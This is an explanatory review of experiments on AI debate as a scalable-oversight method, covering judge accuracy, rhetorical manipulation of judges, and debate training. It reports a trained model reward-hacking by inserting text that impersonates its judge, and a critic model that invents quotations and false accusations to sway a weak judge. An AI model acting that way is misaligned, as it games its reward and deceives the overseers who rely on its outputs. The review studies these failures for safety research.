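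An honest debater might win because a lie is hard to keep up against a good opponent, as the refutation claim predicts, or because the judge can look up the decisive fact. People want debate for questions whose answers they can't look up, so it matters which of these happened in each experiment.

### Quotations that a debater can't fake

The first attempts to help human judges with debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who hadn't read the whole text then chose between the two answers. Reading the arguments didn't make them more accurate. Debates normally include replies, so the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans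 Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were still about equally accurate with and without the arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with a longer and freer format. They took questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters from QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension problems. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The debaters had read the story but the judge never saw it, which is called an information gap. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

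Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge decided to stop. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was word for word. In one round, the two debaters could therefore reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge's score was:

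score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who assigns 80% to the correct answer loses 0.32 points, and one who assigns 90% loses 0.15, so that increase in confidence makes up for three extra rounds. A judge who assigns 20% loses 2.32 points. Judges therefore scored best by reporting their doubts honestly and stopping once another round would probably teach them little.

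The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference. The debates were also about a third shorter and used 61% as much quoted text. All 19 participants worked for New York University, and 12 of them belonged to its debate team.

In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of these debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters would make debate better and consultancy worse.

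When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate and consultancy produced the same results. That fits the team's prediction, since GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the humans, but it means that in 2023 only human debaters had produced a benefit over consultancy. The two conditions also weren't perfectly matched, because the team began the debates in February and developed consultancy only in June.

### Why a quotation is like a stone on the board

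A verified quotation resembles a stone in Go in that everyone can see it, neither debater can alter it or take it back, and arguing can't remove it. The revealed pixel had the same role in OpenAI's game with a hidden photograph.

However, a judge has to decide what a quotation shows, whereas the rules of Go determine what each stone is worth at the end of the game. In an invented story, for example, a captain turns her ship round because the fuel is running out. A liar who has to blame a mutiny can accurately quote "the crew would not meet her eye", and the honest debater can quote "the needle touched empty". The judge still has to work out which quotation explains the captain's decision.

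The honest debater also can't quote a passage to show that there was no mutiny. She can only point out that her opponent would have quoted the mutiny if there had been one. This is a good argument if the judge believes the opponent looked for one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes describing a human judge's checks by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Software can bring both error rates close to zero when the claim is that certain words are in the story, but the rates depend on the reader and the story when the claim is that those words explain the captain's decision.

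### Stronger debaters, same hidden stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and models as judges. Each debate lasted three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words. Software compared every quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified ones. The table shows how often judges chose correctly when the debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo.

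| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

With debate, people who had never seen the story did almost as well as people who had read it.

Khan and colleagues also tested the refutation claim more directly than earlier studies had. They made 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness, partly by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to like best. They held a tournament and gave each debater one Elo rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The ratings for the correct answer were higher, and the gap widened as the debaters became more persuasive. They conclude that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates about these stories.

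Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers gained more, and the judge's accuracy fell.

The comparison with consultancy may overstate the benefit of debate, however. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the language-model judge in this earlier work was far too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since half of the consultant's answers were wrong, such a judge could be right at most about 60% of the time, even if it rejected only wrong answers. Much of the 22-point difference between consultancy and debate could therefore come from this judge believing consultants too readily.

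In the follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and his co-authors trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters to win, instead of choosing among arguments written by an already trained model. The questions were again about stories that the judge could see only through quotations. Michael told his audience that debate was the only method for which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

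The follow-up also tested double consultancy, a fairer comparison in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two advisers never reply to each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that this was the strongest of the alternatives to debate. Some of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore comes from the judge hearing both sides, which doesn't require any rebuttal.

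All of these successes depended on the judge being able to trust short excerpts from a text. Both sides could quote the text, so quoting alone didn't favour honesty. The honest debater had an advantage because the stories contained more good evidence for the true answer, and the debater could show it to the judge. Lies were hard to sustain in these experiments largely because the judge could in effect look up the decisive part of the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole passage, which suggests that the debaters helped mainly by finding the evidence.

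### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. The judges were weaker language models than the debaters. On many of these tasks, the judge saw the same material as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was being less capable. The paper compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone.

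Debate again did better than consultancy, though by a smaller margin than with hidden stories. But without an information gap, it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone, and it could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Beating the judge alone is the harder test, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can be worse than no consultant, so a method can beat consultancy without helping the judge.

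*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, explains some of this inconsistency. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic then says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer argues alone for its solution, and no model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

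The problems had answers that a program could check. One set had 976 programming problems, and the other, ARC-AGI-2, had 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which scores each judge separately on the correct and the incorrect solutions and averages the two. They didn't use simple accuracy because a judge who approves everything looks good when most solutions are correct. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is right 70% of the time but never catches a mistake. Its macro-F1 is about 0.41, the average of about 0.82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones.

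The next table shows the change in this score, in percentage points, from consultancy to debate. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
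| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

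Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

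Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't produce the same benefit.

Later replies made no measurable difference. A judge who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement did as well as one who saw the whole debate, and the two agreed on 94–99% of verdicts. This weakens the comparison with Go, where playing on is useful because each reply tests the previous move. In these debates, one good criticism was enough, and the judge could confirm it by running through a test case or comparing it with a grid.

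These experiments also contained no deliberate lies. A proposer defended a wrong solution because it had made a mistake, and the critic could agree with a correct one. In a reply to a comment on the forum version, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers conceded that their form of debate isn't adversarial. It is more like a good referee report than a contest with a liar. The experiments show how a capable critic can help a judge who is willing and able to check.

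Even when problems are checkable, someone has to verify the answer key. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong and that the researchers abandoned several collections as a result.

### Judges who fall for rhetoric

The same criticism can succeed or fail depending on how a debater presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often believed guilty. Their instructions allowed them to interpret the facts in the story but not to invent any. The judges hadn't read the story.

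The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement:

- anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one heard first
- a preference for longer answers
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies
- a tendency to trust technical-sounding language

They did this sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the other side, which let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. They produced 68 debates, four of them without any tricks. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the culprit.

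The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side with an even chance of winning would win almost 59% of the time if it used a trick. The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, because only a fraction of the judges saw each one. The experiment supports the claim that this general kind of manipulation works, but doesn't show which tricks are responsible.

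Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for rhetoric that worked. They tried each debate on six language models and kept it only if the trick moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Ordinary jargon or long-windedness might therefore affect people less than the versions they kept. But training a debater would also select for what works, and could do so over many more attempts.

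The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick. The opponent's speeches still answered the original version, so the opponent never said that a long speech was padding or that an argument was circular. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible judges are when nobody points out the manipulation, which limits what it shows about debate. Pointing it out might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but perhaps those 88 people were simply more careful readers.

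On average, judges did little better than a coin toss. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier.

That result contrasts with the 84% and 88% in the experiments with verified quotations. Here, too, the facts were supposed to be true, but a detective story contains many suspicious details about both suspects. The judge also couldn't question the debaters or ask for another round. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. So the judges who did well may have been those who found evidence in the debate that served the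 same purpose as a decisive quotation.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike judges of hidden stories, judges of real disputes often start with a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. People gave their opinion of a claim, heard an AI debate or an AI consultant, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference in final accuracy was significant at the 1% level.

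Consultants lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream views, whose beliefs were more often correct to begin with. When the consultant disagreed with them, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A consultant arguing alone could talk people out of a correct belief, but an opponent largely prevented this.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question to which the belief was relevant. The debates involved no hidden text and no software to verify quotations, so this is one of the better tests of whether truth has an advantage in argument alone.

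Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. However, the debate group started lower, and random changes of answer would move its accuracy towards 50%, so it is safer to compare the final figures. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, which gives the final difference of 9 points a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 15 points. The experiment shows that judges became more accurate after debate, but it is too small to establish that debate works better than consultancy.

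Taken together, the four comparisons with human judges are more persuasive than this one is alone.

| Debaters | Subject | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden stories | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden stories | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | COVID-19 claims | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate's advantage is about 10 points each time, but judges' accuracy differs widely. Judges were wrong about one time in seven when they had verified quotations from a story, and about two times in five when they had only the debaters' word. This is consistent with the idea that looking things up accounts for most of a judge's accuracy and opposition adds a modest amount.

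Language-model judges gained much less in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Without an implanted belief, they already answered most questions correctly before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or false belief, some improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 instead became more entrenched, and the accuracy of copies given a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after they read the debate.

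Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The models acting as judges already had the information, or had instructions to believe something else, and those instructions may have left them unsure whether to play a part or weigh the evidence. The finding still matters because the 2018 proposal relies on models to do most of the judging during training.

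Combining verdicts from several judges also helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Increasing a panel of models from three to seven did not improve results significantly, probably because similar judges make similar mistakes. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict whether or not it was right.

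The honest side may have had too easy a task in these debates. Claude Opus 4.5 was trained to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop the two sides from converging on the same position. A model with this training is easier to beat when it lies than one whose training rewarded successful lies. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

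Judges' existing knowledge can also mislead experimenters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple form of assistance had seemed to help evaluators, and warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. Experimenters can't tell from accuracy alone whether a judge followed an argument or just kept an opinion that happened to be correct, so it helps that both of these experiments asked for the judge's opinion beforehand.

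### Training on the verdicts

Most of these experiments measured verdicts on debates between models that had already been trained. The original proposal was to use debate as a training method, in which verdicts are supposed to make later answers more honest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model answers questions, a second scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The danger is reward hacking, in which the first model learns to get high scores without answering correctly. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They kept these answers out of the training and used them only for evaluation.

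A training step in their debate works like this:

1. Alice solves a problem and states a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short criticism.
3. A weaker model judges eight times whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob, and training improved it in both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout.

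Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her answers became less accurate. She learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial, and its verdicts matched the truth less and less.

With Bob criticising her solutions, the verdicts remained about as reliable as at the start, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate's peak was also slightly higher, 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and Kenton and colleagues put the probability that it was really higher at 99.87%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Somebody training a model without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, and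 so wouldn't know when to stop.

Alice's accuracy is also the right thing to measure, because users of the trained model may see only the opening answer.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice fooled this judge very quickly. Adding Bob's criticism helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, in line with what Elasky and colleagues found. An extra round may therefore be useful mainly when the judge can't check the work without it.

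But in the debates that produced this improvement, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and he used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The weakened judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she adopted the same style and accused Bob in turn, but her reply still drew the judge's attention back to the mathematical details.

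Software could have caught the invented quotations immediately by comparing them with Alice's solution. Khan and colleagues' tool checked quotations against their stories in the same way. Without such a tool, Bob could quote text that Alice never wrote, whereas a Go player can't claim a stone that isn't on the board.

The balance between the players was also fragile. In early runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic who exploits the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models. They prevented this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words, but the limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They mention that in a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues saw answers improve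 while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

Another test bears on whether lies are harder to tell than to refute. To refute a lie, a debater must recognise the error and demonstrate it to the judge. When Bob's reward was based on the correct answers, he learned to recognise whether Alice's solutions were right. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, he improved only slowly. So the model learned to recognise wrong answers much more readily than to demonstrate the errors to this judge.

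In a more encouraging test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but as training went on she began solving the problems instead, because correct answers won more often. This supports the hope that honesty can be the easier way to win, at least in mathematics. But Alice also stopped following the instruction when she was trained without Bob, and an instruction is easier to overcome than a deceptive strategy learned in training.

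The judge in these experiments could check a good deal for itself. The unweakened version solved about two thirds of the problems on its own, and it could follow a calculation line by line when a critic drew attention to one. Bob's best criticisms, such as pointing out a skipped step, worked because the judge could confirm them.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* examines generating many attempts and keeping those that win, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding a critic made the proposer's answers more accurate, but selecting the critic's statements for their success in debates added little. As in the work on code and puzzles, having a competent critic mattered more than making that critic better at winning.

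### Cases that nobody has tested

None of these experiments trained debaters at length against human judges. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, while Kenton and colleagues let strategies emerge in training but used a model as the judge. Nobody therefore knows how far beyond 8.6 points a debater could move people after practising on them thousands of times, or how much of that effect an opponent trained the same way would reverse.

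The questions were also easier for the judges than the ones debate is meant for. People with time to read the science fiction stories could answer the questions about them, and the models judging mathematics could solve many of the problems themselves. Researchers put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text or choosing a smaller model, but they did not test disputes whose subject the judge couldn't have understood even with all the evidence and plenty of time. To score such an experiment, they would need to know the right answer from some other source.

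None of the experiments measured how often a trained debater wins with an obfuscated argument. Short mathematics problems and reading comprehension questions give a liar little opportunity to build one. Kenton and colleagues consider tasks without a checkable answer the most important open case, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in those tasks. Such tasks include summarizing very long documents, open-ended research, and most of the work for which a supervisor would need help.
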